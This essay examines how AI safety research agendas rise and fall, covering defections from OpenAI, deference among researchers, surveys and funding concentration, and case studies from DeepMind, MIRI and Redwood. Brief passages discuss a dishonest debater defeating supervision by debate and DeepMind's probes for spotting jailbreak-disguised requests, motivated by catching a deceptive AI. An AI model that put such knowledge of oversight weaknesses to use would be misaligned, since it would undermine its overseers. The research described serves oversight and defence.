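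This answers part of Hirschman's worry that managers learn little from exit, because they can see what the leavers wanted by watching a successful rival. But Amodei is judging his own company, and the comparison between Anthropic and OpenAI is weaker than he suggests because they differ in much more than their approach to safety. A new company can also make the original problem worse. Coxon said researchers carry on despite the dangers because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop, and Anthropic gave OpenAI's researchers one more competitor to worry about.

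A departure gives the field a new direction only if the people who leave work on something others neglect. By Kitcher's reasoning, a second company betting on scaling and safety adds less than its size suggests. Anthropic's interpretability team is a better example of a gain. Amodei says the company funded it for about four years while it had no commercial value. Christiano's departure led to the Alignment Research Center (ARC). METR, which measures what AI models can do, began there as ARC Evals, according to METR's *Paul Christiano*. Irving's departure led to Resolution, which now employs several of the agent foundations researchers who had worked at MIRI.

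These successes are also a biased sample, because a researcher who leaves, fails to find funding and takes an ordinary programming job founds no organization that an outsider could count. The famous cases show that a research direction can survive its advocates' departure, but not how often it does.

People who leave on good terms may also regain some influence. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, appointed Christiano to its board and to the committee that oversees the company's safety and security practices. He is a non-voting observer on the company's own board. The role gives him a say in safeguards, which is different from deciding what OpenAI's alignment researchers work on.

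### Which directions can move

The two groups that left OpenAI around the start of 2021 needed very different amounts of money. When Christiano published *Announcing the Alignment Research Center* (2021) that April, he was the center's only researcher and was working on theory. A month later, Anthropic announced that it had raised $124 million. Its founders wanted to train large models, so they could pursue their research direction outside OpenAI only because investors were willing to pay for a new laboratory.

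Leaving to compete has become more expensive. Amodei recalls measuring the early scaling trends on models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, while the largest models now cost many thousands of times as much. A few famous researchers might still raise enough money to do it, but most could not.

Irving says some research is easiest inside an AI company, such as reinforcement learning at full scale and work that needs complete access to the internals of the most capable models. He thinks people at these companies easily come to see such work as the important part of safety research, as he once did. Researchers elsewhere can study mathematical models of superintelligent AI or design small experiments around a problem they expect to appear later.

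Beth Barnes ran an experiment of this second kind at OpenAI, with people in place of AI systems. Two debaters argued about a physics problem in front of a judge who didn't know the answer. A dishonest debater could win by making an argument so long and complicated that neither debater could find the flaw. This is a problem for plans to supervise advanced AI by having models debate each other, and Irving says nobody has a good solution. A small nonprofit could also have run those debates.

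Policy research can also move elsewhere, though Brundage expected to lose some information about the newest AI systems in exchange for more freedom to publish. He thought he could manage with what was public. An interpretability researcher who needs access to the internals of an unreleased model would find leaving much harder.

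## Surveys, funding data and deference across the field

An organization can drop a research direction without doing it much harm if other organizations judge that direction independently. The best way to test whether they do would be to ask alignment researchers to rate the main agendas before hearing what anyone else thought. Nobody appears to have done this. The available evidence consists of surveys of people who had already heard each other's opinions, lists of grants, and essays by researchers who think the field has taken a wrong direction.

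### What researchers say about their field

*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports on interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. When asked what big mistakes the community had made or was making, four thought that its members didn't think for themselves enough and that some adopted the views of a small elite too readily. One suspected that many people defer without realizing it. If so, asking people whether they defer will miss much of it.

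Eight people called the community too insular, but the most common complaint, raised by nine, was that it relied too much on abstract theoretical arguments, and four said this of its research as well. That complaint gives little support to agent foundations, which is theoretical research. Evan Hubinger defended MIRI's theoretical work as the best anyone could do before there were capable general-purpose models to experiment on, though he thought the best research was now all empirical. If most researchers gave up on theory for his reason, they were responding to the same evidence and didn't need to copy anyone.

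McLean chose interviewees partly for their seniority and range of opinions, and partly because they were easy to reach. He approached MIRI, which several interviewees criticized, but nobody there was available. He warned that interviewees who didn't mention a complaint might still have agreed with it.

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes a larger survey from spring 2024. AE Studio, which wants to pursue neglected approaches to alignment, asked roughly 125 researchers for their own views and then asked them to predict the community's views. The researchers were most excited about interpretability and evaluations (tests of what a model can do or tends to do) and much less excited about theory, and they predicted this ranking accurately.

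Their accuracy is evidence against the idea that theory was unpopular because many researchers privately admired it but assumed their colleagues didn't. That would have made their predictions for it too low. They did misjudge their colleagues on timelines. Most didn't expect human-level AI within five years but thought their colleagues did. A leader in 2024 could have rejected a slow project because "everyone" expected such AI by 2029 and heard no objection, even though most people in the room privately doubted it.

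Accurate predictions don't rule out an information cascade, though, because people in a cascade sincerely believe that the popular choice is better.

The respondents also doubted that existing agendas covered the plausible approaches well. According to AE Studio, fewer than one in ten thought today's methods would solve the core problem before human-level AI arrived. Respondents could have these doubts and still prefer the popular agendas, just as each of Kitcher's chemists could think crystallography the most promising method and still want someone else to build models.

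AE Studio recruited almost all its respondents through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. About 60% had been in the field for less than two years, so many had probably relied on other people's judgement when they chose an agenda. AE Studio also counted only researchers who currently had grants. If funders prefer evaluations to theory, a survey of the people they fund will tend to show the same preference.

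A parallel survey suggests that people judge what their community believes partly by where its money goes. AE Studio asked about 250 effective altruists, none of them in technical alignment, to rate various causes. The respondents predicted that the community would rate AI risk and other existential risks highest, but their own ratings put global health and animal welfare higher. AE Studio noticed that funding matched the predictions better than it matched the ratings. Alignment researchers did not misjudge their community's views on research directions in this way. They may simply have agreed with their funders, or they may have already adopted their funders' views.

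Even an accurate poll can make an opinion look better supported than it is. Suppose n researchers each misjudge an agenda by a random amount of the same typical size, and any two researchers' errors have correlation ρ because they read the same papers or trust the same people. Their average opinion is then as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent opinions. If ρ is 0.2, McLean's 17 interviewees are worth about four independent people and AE Studio's 125 respondents about five. No poll of such people, however large, would be worth more than five. The 0.2 is invented, and a high correlation wouldn't prove deference, since people who trust the same misleading experiment also make the same mistake.

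A more recent survey shows how deference can affect a poll's results. In February 2026, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in the field, gave their views on priorities, and 43 wanted more work on the danger that people will use AI to seize power. One critic objected that the organizers had invited people partly for sharing a set of ideas, given them memos in which prominent members of the group promoted this concern, polled them, and then reported that leaders agreed. The person who ran the survey replied that many respondents had probably answered before reading the memos. The times of the responses could help settle whether they had. The survey reveals little about technical agendas, but only 15% of respondents chose technical research when asked to pick up to three sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources.

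### Where the money comes from

Funders could narrow the field even if every researcher thought independently. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is by far the largest funder. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The table uses estimates from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which covers philanthropic funders but not AI companies' spending on their own safety teams.

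| Funder | Gave in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M |
| Six smaller funders | $32M | $93M |
| Coefficient Giving's share | 72% | 54% |

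The shares are rough because some money appears in two rows and Coefficient Giving's billion dollars also covers catastrophic risks besides AI. Coefficient Giving put its 2025 commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building at $351 million, which would make its share 69%.

The funders overlap, so the fall to 54% is a smaller gain in independence than it looks. Moskovitz is also paying for $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and he was listed as a funder of the first round of Lightcone Commons, a grant-making scheme that Oliver Habryka announced in July. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had all been in the field for a long time.

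Who judges proposals may matter more to an unpopular agenda than who funds them. Lightcone Commons has fifteen evaluators, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Richard Ngo, who are unlikely to share all of Coefficient Giving's tastes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets around 40 people approve fast grants from budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each. If each of them had an independent 5% chance of backing a strange proposal, the chance that at least one would is 87%, compared with 5% if they all thought alike.

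A dominant funder can have strong preferences. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks*, a machine-generated page, quotes a LessWrong analysis that found Open Philanthropy made $28 million in technical safety grants in 2024, with 68% going to evaluations and benchmarks. That left about $9 million for all other technical safety work. A single year of grants doesn't show whether the funder's preferences caused this split, since it may have received few good proposals on other subjects.

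Coefficient Giving, which had favoured evaluations, has since supported other work too. In 2025 it launched a $40 million call for technical proposals, according to Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*. That October it argued in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that a wider range of funders would let people explore more research directions. Its $160 million grant to Resolution, for alignment theory, is almost six times the total that the LessWrong analysis found for 2024. The grant is good for theorists, but it shows how much the balance of the field depends on one organization's decisions.

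The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million, gives researchers another place to apply, though its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft as well as philanthropic funders. Nobody has published how much each contributed, so outsiders can't tell how much of the money comes from companies that sell AI.

### Which directions grew and which shrank

Interpretability and evaluations have clearly benefited the most. Transformer's report on the field's insularity describes a surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a model. Dan Hendrycks called the surge "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers". Two academics, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, gave more cheerful reasons for joining in: there is "free pizza", students need advisers,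 and funders need people to fund.

Despite the popularity of mechanistic interpretability, Transformer also reports that Google DeepMind was pulling back from some of its work in the area. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* describes a newer approach, in which researchers use simpler tools on specific safety problems instead of trying to reverse-engineer a model completely. If researchers moved to it because the older methods disappointed them, they were following evidence, but if they moved because DeepMind did, they may have been deferring to others again.

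MIRI stopped supporting agent foundations research in 2024, and the Long-Term Future Fund announced its closure in August 2026. The fund had typically made 100 to 200 grants a year, of $5,000 to $200,000 each, to individuals and new projects. Its replacement expects to give about $4 million in 2026. A researcher with an unusual idea and no employer can apply elsewhere, but some of the largest funders, such as Macroscopic and Astralis, mostly seek out projects themselves.

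Measuring these changes properly would require knowing how many people work on each agenda. The closest available source is *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the third annual catalogue of its kind, whose entries include estimates of full-time staff. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and said they weren't specialists in almost all of the subjects, so a small change in the estimates from one year to the next may be noise.

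Papers are easier to count than people, but counting them overstates the share of researchers in areas that publish quickly. The *Shallow Review* website lists 34 papers for capability evaluations and 13 for evaluations of autonomy. Suppose 30 people work on evaluations and each write two papers a year, while 30 theorists each write one every two years. The evaluators will publish 60 papers a year and the theorists 15.

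Data on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants have a similar limitation. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* groups the 89 organizations the fund supported into causes such as AI and biological risks. To find out whether the fund widened the choice of alignment agendas, someone would have to re-sort the AI grants by research direction.

### Two accounts of a narrow field

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has mentored newcomers at MIRI and elsewhere, argues in *The problem of graceful deference* (Benson-Tilsen, 2025) that people trying to prevent an AI catastrophe overinvested in technical research and underinvested in convincing everyone not to build human-level AI. He blames deference, and calls this a correlated failure because many people relied on Yudkowsky's strategic judgement and so made the same mistake. He worked on decision theory in 2016, and when people asked why, he would explain how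 it might help with alignment. He wishes he had first told them that he did it mainly because Yudkowsky had been working on it, it seemed interesting, and he knew mathematics.

This confession is better evidence than a complaint about other people's conformity, though he made it about nine years later. The confession is about neglecting advocacy, and the technical agenda that benefited at the time was close to agent foundations. Agent foundations may therefore have gained from an earlier consensus in the field, although the current one seems to put it at a disadvantage.

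Benson-Tilsen's *Dangers of deference* (2022) describes problems that the standard cascade model leaves out. People who expect to defer have less reason to look for evidence, so the group learns less. They may also try to infer a leader's beliefs from his actions and end up adopting beliefs he doesn't hold.

MIRI's retreat from agent foundations may have discouraged others from pursuing similar work. A researcher MIRI had once supported wrote that when it "essentially declared defeat", many people concluded that any similar approach was doomed. But MIRI's leaders had only doubted that such work would succeed in time, and someone who expected AI to arrive later could accept that and still work on agent foundations. The researcher also thought MIRI had given too little attention to existing fields such as learning theory and control theory, so its failure was poor evidence about what others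 might achieve. They had felt uneasy criticizing MIRI while it was paying them, although it never pressured them to keep quiet.

Wei Dai wasn't satisfied with Benson-Tilsen's account. He thought several of Yudkowsky's strategic mistakes were obvious at the time, and that someone planning a career in AI safety could have studied these questions before deferring to anyone. Benson-Tilsen answered that the questions were all difficult, that nobody could investigate everything, and that he had told dozens of newcomers to defer less.

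Some of McLean's interviewees explained the neglect of policy differently. One blamed rationalists' general mistrust of governments. Another suspected that people had persuaded themselves that the technical work they already enjoyed was the best way to save the world. Many people who like mathematics could make that mistake independently of one another.

John Wentworth's explanation also rests mainly on researchers' preference for easier problems. *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024) begins with the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight, because that is where he can see. Wentworth had hoped alignment would develop into a mature science with a shared paradigm, but by December 2024 he had mostly given up that hope. He thought work on easy problems had won the competition for researchers' attention. In one of his examples, a researcher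 called Carol considers a hard problem, finds nowhere to start, and turns back to something easier.

One reader doubted that people behave like Carol, arguing that the community rewards those who point out new difficulties. Another compared Wentworth to the language researchers who insisted that neural networks were learning only the surface of language, even as the networks kept improving. An organizer of ILIAD, a conference Wentworth had praised, found his dismissal of most alignment research silly and defended several of the popular agendas. The disagreement is partly about whether the problems researchers can make progress on are the ones that need solving. If interpretability turns out to be enough, they will have been right to start there.

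A small research direction can also lose funding for reasons unrelated to its research, because it depends on a few people and a decision about any one of them can affect it. According to Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant recommendation for Wentworth in October 2026 because of public statements that the fund found objectionable.

### Telling the explanations apart

The field's concentration on a few directions could come from deference, shared evidence, funders' preferences or the ease of some kinds of work, and each explanation leads to different predictions.

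| Explanation | Ratings before researchers hear others' views | Response to new money for a neglected agenda | What makes people change agendas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | More varied than they are now | Weak, unless someone prominent approves | A leader's change of mind, even without new results |
| Shared evidence | Already similar | Weak | New results, whoever produces them |
| Funders' preferences | Higher for neglected agendas than their staffing suggests | Strong | Grants and jobs |
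| Ease of the work | High for importance but low for tractability | People apply, then drift towards easier problems | Better tools or a clear benchmark |

A little evidence on funding comes from the Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI that accepts correction from people, one of the less popular subjects in AE Studio's survey. According to Manifund, more than 100 people or groups applied to the fund's first round, and eight of them were awarded a total of $132,000. This suggests that some researchers were waiting for funding. The evidence would be stronger if the fund published how many of the rejected proposals were good, since some people will apply for almost any grant.

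Ease of publication also seems to affect what researchers work on, at least inside companies. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's policy, communications and legal staff reviewed papers, mostly for how they would look. He said this affected which projects people took on, because they saw little point in work they might not be able to publish. Researchers may therefore avoid a subject even if they think it is important and aren't deferring to anyone.

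Several causes can also work together. Funders may prefer evaluations because their results are easy to judge, and newcomers may copy the people who receive the grants and then produce real evidence that evaluations are useful. A survey five years later would find broad agreement that evaluations are useful, and each respondent could give a sensible reason for that view.

These causes would be easier to separate if people who change a probability because of others' opinions also stated their original estimate, as *Tools for deferring gracefully* (Benson-Tilsen, 2025) recommends. It also recommends naming sources, so that listeners don't count the same evidence twice. Benson-Tilsen has often seen newcomers at workshops ask established researchers what to work on, and he never found a way to make them see that they were "downloading a consensus".

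A large training programme could measure this directly by asking 400 applicants to rank several agendas from short, neutral descriptions, and telling a random half of them which organizations worked on each. If 30% of the uninformed group and 42% of the informed group put interpretability first, the names would have moved 12% of the informed group towards it. A gap at least that large would occur about 1% of the time if the names had no effect. The applicants might be right to trust those organizations, but the programme would know how many of its future interpretability researchers had chosen the field because of who was already in it.

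## Cases where dissent changed the agenda

In the first of the four cases below, an employee argued for a research direction his chief executive doubted, and the organization took it up. In the other three, leaders dropped their own projects.

### Language models at DeepMind

In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo recalls that around 2018 the few people at DeepMind who thought seriously about human-level AI mostly expected it to need a body, at least a simulated one. One team was building a huge game world called Gaia, where AI agents would develop intelligence by hunting and eating each other. Ngo doesn't think anything came of the project.

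According to *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026), Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive at the time, doubted that language alone would get far for two reasons. The first was grounding, the connection between words and experience. A system that had read all of Wikipedia would know a lot, but he didn't think it would understand how heavy a glass feels. The second was that human behaviour seemed far too varied for any collection of text to cover. He would have guessed that describing it took about 10⁵⁰ bits, but the roughly 14 trillion words on the internet turned out to be nearly enough.

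Geoffrey Irving came to DeepMind from OpenAI and argued the opposite. According to a passage from Mallaby's book that Ngo quotes, Irving reproduced a paper he had written at OpenAI called "Language Is Enough". The paper's argument was that the text people write already contains much of what they have learned from experiencing the world. One of the best reasons for Irving's confidence was that OpenAI had built models more than ten times larger than GPT-2, but he wasn't free to tell his new colleagues.

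In 2020, Irving and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Irving then led the development of Sparrow, which used human feedback to turn such a model into a chatbot. Hassabis later said he had expected this to fail because it "seemed too easy", but "the team went ahead and did it". He now thinks language models work partly because human feedback, the step he had doubted, helps ground them.

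Irving's team didn't have to convince Hassabis before running the experiment, which may have mattered more than the quality of their argument. But Hassabis was looking back on a success. Mallaby spent more than thirty hours talking to him, according to CFR, so his book is a good source for Hassabis's opinions but a weaker one for how many other projects Hassabis stopped because he expected them to fail.

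Language models also served DeepMind's commercial interests. According to Mallaby, Irving's message was partly that a race had begun and DeepMind was behind. Jan Leike's 2019 talk to DeepMind's safety team also relied on existing methods scaling up, but it won little sympathy at the company. The comparison isn't exact, because Leike's talk was about when human-level AI would arrive, but a company probably listens more carefully to a dissenter who has just seen what its main rival is building.

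It is also unclear how much of Irving's safety agenda DeepMind adopted. Irving told Filan (2022), in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, that he worked on language because people use it to discuss what they want. He hoped to find ways for people and machines to talk through a problem so that a person could check a complicated answer by reading a small part of the reasoning. His team had not yet built the full version, with long debates over several rounds. Meanwhile, Sparrow became important for Gemini, Google's commercial model. Ngo writes that Irving, Leike and Paul Christiano had all justified human feedback as a first step towards better oversight, and that the next step largely never came.

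Irving conceded to Filan that his work improved AI capabilities and might bring human-level AI sooner. He thought it was still necessary, because people need some way to oversee systems whose full reasoning they can't follow. If Ngo is right, the company adopted the part of Irving's direction that improved its products and used the rest much less.

### Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few entries from a very long list. Interpretability researchers hoped each entry would match a concept people can understand.

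Google DeepMind's interpretability team had put a lot of effort into autoencoders. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the team's test of whether they were useful. The team reasoned that if autoencoders would one day help people catch a deceptive AI, they should already help with something. They chose to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, partly because they expected autoencoders to have an advantage there. They trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on requests disguised with unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its rules.

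The competing method was a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity directly as input. It was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. A detector that used about 20 of the autoencoder's entries could learn the training examples but did distinctly worse on the new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap.

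Smith and colleagues found this disheartening but didn't think it was enough to change direction. They were also influenced by negative results from other projects and by how rarely anyone had shown autoencoders beating a simpler method. An example with invented numbers shows why the combination could change their minds. Suppose autoencoders would win 60% of fair tests if they were a major advance, and 20% if they weren't. Someone who starts at 3 to 1 in favour of a major advance should still be at 3 to 2 in favour after one loss, but about 5 to 1 against after four independent losses.

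The results weren't fully independent, because one of the other papers, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), shared two authors with the DeepMind report. But the researchers had hoped for a different answer. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes several promising results that disappeared once they found a strong enough simple method to compare with, which was discouraging because they "really wanted SAEs to win".

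By December 2025 the team had gone further. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's move from reverse-engineering models to working on problems directly relevant to making advanced AI go well, with progress measured on practical tasks. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads the team, cited work at Anthropic in which simply adjusting a model's internal activity was more effective than complicated methods. According to Wiblin, Nanda now thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead.

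Other researchers disagree. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which its author wrote in a personal capacity and not for OpenAI's interpretability team, calls such reports greatly exaggerated. It points to progress in finding simple circuits that faithfully describe parts of a network, and argues that real understanding makes it much easier to work out what is going on. A critic of the DeepMind team's post wrote that researchers can rarely predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin, for example, could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post, argues that when a field pursues both understanding and better scores, work on improving scores displaces work on understanding.

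The critics are right that the choice of task matters. A linear probe needs labelled examples of what to look for, so it can't help much when nobody knows what is wrong with a model. Smith and colleagues still recommend autoencoders for exploring such failures. However, they picked a task on which they expected autoencoders to do well, published their reasons, and said that others should continue the work. This looks like prioritization, at least from outside. They don't say whether anyone on the team wanted to carry on as before.

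### Leaders who gave up on their own projects

In 2020, MIRI announced that the research push it began in 2017 had largely failed. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky were giving up on work that they themselves had been most excited about. No single test showed the failure, and Soares couldn't tell whether the team had carried out the work badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. He and Yudkowsky had lost hope partly because progress seemed too slow for the time left. A year earlier, MIRI had still felt it was making "steady progress", although the concrete results had disappointed it.

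A change in working conditions may have helped. During the pandemic, many of MIRI's researchers moved to quieter places and lived together. MIRI reported that they got feedback faster, ran more experiments on the questions their plans depended on, and changed plans more often as a result. It said the biggest such change was pulling back from the 2017 research.

Many staff members, including Soares, still had some hope for the underlying theory. MIRI let some of them try to rescue the work, which gave the new minority a chance to prove the leaders wrong. Others left because they were particularly suited to the research MIRI was dropping.

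MIRI's leaders had lost faith in their own approach, but they remained pessimistic about most other alignment proposals and expected their next directions to look unlike the popular ones. Because MIRI was now less sure which approach was best, it considered hosting a more diverse set of projects, but it later scaled back its research ambitions instead.

Redwood Research's leaders also abandoned early projects, including an attempt to train a model never to describe injuries, before the organization settled on AI control. Jacob Steinhardt complained that they had kept using failing methods for too long. The public record of these decisions comes largely from outsiders and doesn't show whether junior staff had argued for stopping sooner.

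A commenter on *What just happened?* describes a side effect of such changes. Redwood chose control for reasons specific to its own position, the commenter writes, but many junior researchers elsewhere took it up without understanding those reasons and mostly wasted their time. The commenter adds that Redwood is now shifting towards how well AI handles conceptual work and has explained this choice far less. This is one person's impression, but it fits the cascade model. Followers who never saw a leader's original reasons can't tell whether to move on when the leader does.

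### What the four cases have in common

| | Quick evidence? | Senior sponsor? | Cheap to try? | Fit with the organization's interests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind takes up language models | Yes, OpenAI already had some | Yes, an experienced recruit, despite the chief executive's doubts | No | Strong, for commercial reasons |
| DeepMind's team turns away from autoencoders | Yes | Yes, the team's leader | Yes | Good, since simple probes are a cheap way to monitor models |
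| MIRI gives up its 2017 research | No, it took about three years | Yes, Soares and Yudkowsky | No, some staff left | Unclear |
| Redwood drops its early projects | Partly, since the model kept failing | Yes, its leaders | Probably, for a small, young group | Unclear |

A senior sponsor is the only factor that appears in every row. Sponsors also seem to have mattered in two cases where a research direction lost out. OpenAI's Superalignment team had less influence after Ilya Sutskever stopped coming to work, and the agent foundations team lost its place at MIRI after Soares and Yudkowsky became pessimistic about its work.

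Six cases are too few to show that sponsorship was decisive. Senior people may back the directions that already look strongest, in which case the evidence would explain the change in agenda. Changes of direction are also easier to find out about when someone senior was involved, because senior people give interviews and write strategy updates.

No junior researcher at the three organizations changed the agenda by arguing for slow work with no commercial value. A junior supporter of agent foundations would usually have to make that argument. The DeepMind cases are therefore encouraging mainly for people whose ideas can be tested within a year.

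### Remedies

A leader could appoint a devil's advocate to argue for a research direction that has no sponsor. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) compared devil's advocates with people who sincerely disagreed with their group, and found that the sincere dissenters led to more and better solutions. One likely explanation is that colleagues don't try as hard to answer an objection when they know the person making it doesn't believe it.

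These were laboratory experiments, and no safety organization appears to have published a similar comparison. The nearest example is Buck Shlegeris's sincere criticism of Thomas Kwa's team at MIRI, which Kwa wished he had heard earlier. Nemeth's result suggests that a group whose staff nearly all believe in agenda A would do better to invite someone who works on B, since asking one of its own staff to defend B for an afternoon can't replace sincere dissent.

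An organization could also reserve part of its budget for work its leaders don't endorse. The most prominent reserved budget was the 20% of its compute that OpenAI promised to one team, but the company had publicly endorsed that team's work, and the team reportedly never received close to that amount. Resolution's plan to let its research directors set their own agendas is closer to the idea but too recent to have produced results. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from the DeepMind team, recommends a smaller version in which researchers follow their curiosity for a limited time and then check what they found on a practical task.

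Limits like this favour ideas that are quick to test. Suppose an organization of twenty reserves two posts for ideas its founder doubts, and each idea has a 5% chance of working. If each person can test one idea a year, they test ten in five years and have a 40% chance that at least one works. If each idea takes both of them two and a half years, they test only two, and the chance falls to about 10%. The founder might still want to fund the slow ideas because one success could be worth much more, but she shouldn't expect two people to produce it soon.

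Outside review has a mixed record. Redwood had Steinhardt as an adviser and answered its anonymous critics before they published, but there is no public evidence that he or the critics led it to drop a project. Other groups' papers did influence Smith and colleagues' decision, because those groups had published comparable tests of the same method. Outsiders can't publish such tests of a secret project or of a theory that very few people understand. Formal reviewers could also share the staff's preference for familiar work, as the studies of selection panels suggest.

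Finally, leaders can write down what would make them reconsider. Smith and colleagues said they might return to autoencoders if they found a particularly important and tractable direction, or if someone made significant progress on the method's core problems. The first condition mostly restates the judgement they had just made. The second is better but still vague. They had already praised a new type of autoencoder for making substantial progress on two known problems, so a supporter could have argued that the condition was already partly met when they published it.

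The team could have used its own experiment to set a firmer condition, for example by agreeing to reconsider autoencoders if one matched the linear probe on unfamiliar jailbreaks. It had pointed out that even a failed test would give people a way to measure later progress. So far there is no sign that the team has returned to this work because its stated conditions were met, and in December it announced a move further away from it.

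Ngo similarly wants individuals to state their cruxes, the beliefs that a decision depends on, and later either admit that a crux was wrong or announce that their cruxes have changed. He prefers personal statements to group ones because no single person has to answer for a group's statement. Ngo argues that if Dario Amodei had publicly said he didn't intend Anthropic to advance AI capabilities, its staff could have responded more easily when the company started to do so.

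Such conditions are harder to write for a theory that won't produce a measurable result for years. One participant in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an online dialogue, would accept a research approach that had either a way to ground it in experiments or a clear argument for why it will eventually be useful. Supporters of agent foundations could offer such an argument long before they could ground the work in experiments. A founder who turned the work down could then say which step of the argument she rejects, and the supporters would know what they had to show her.
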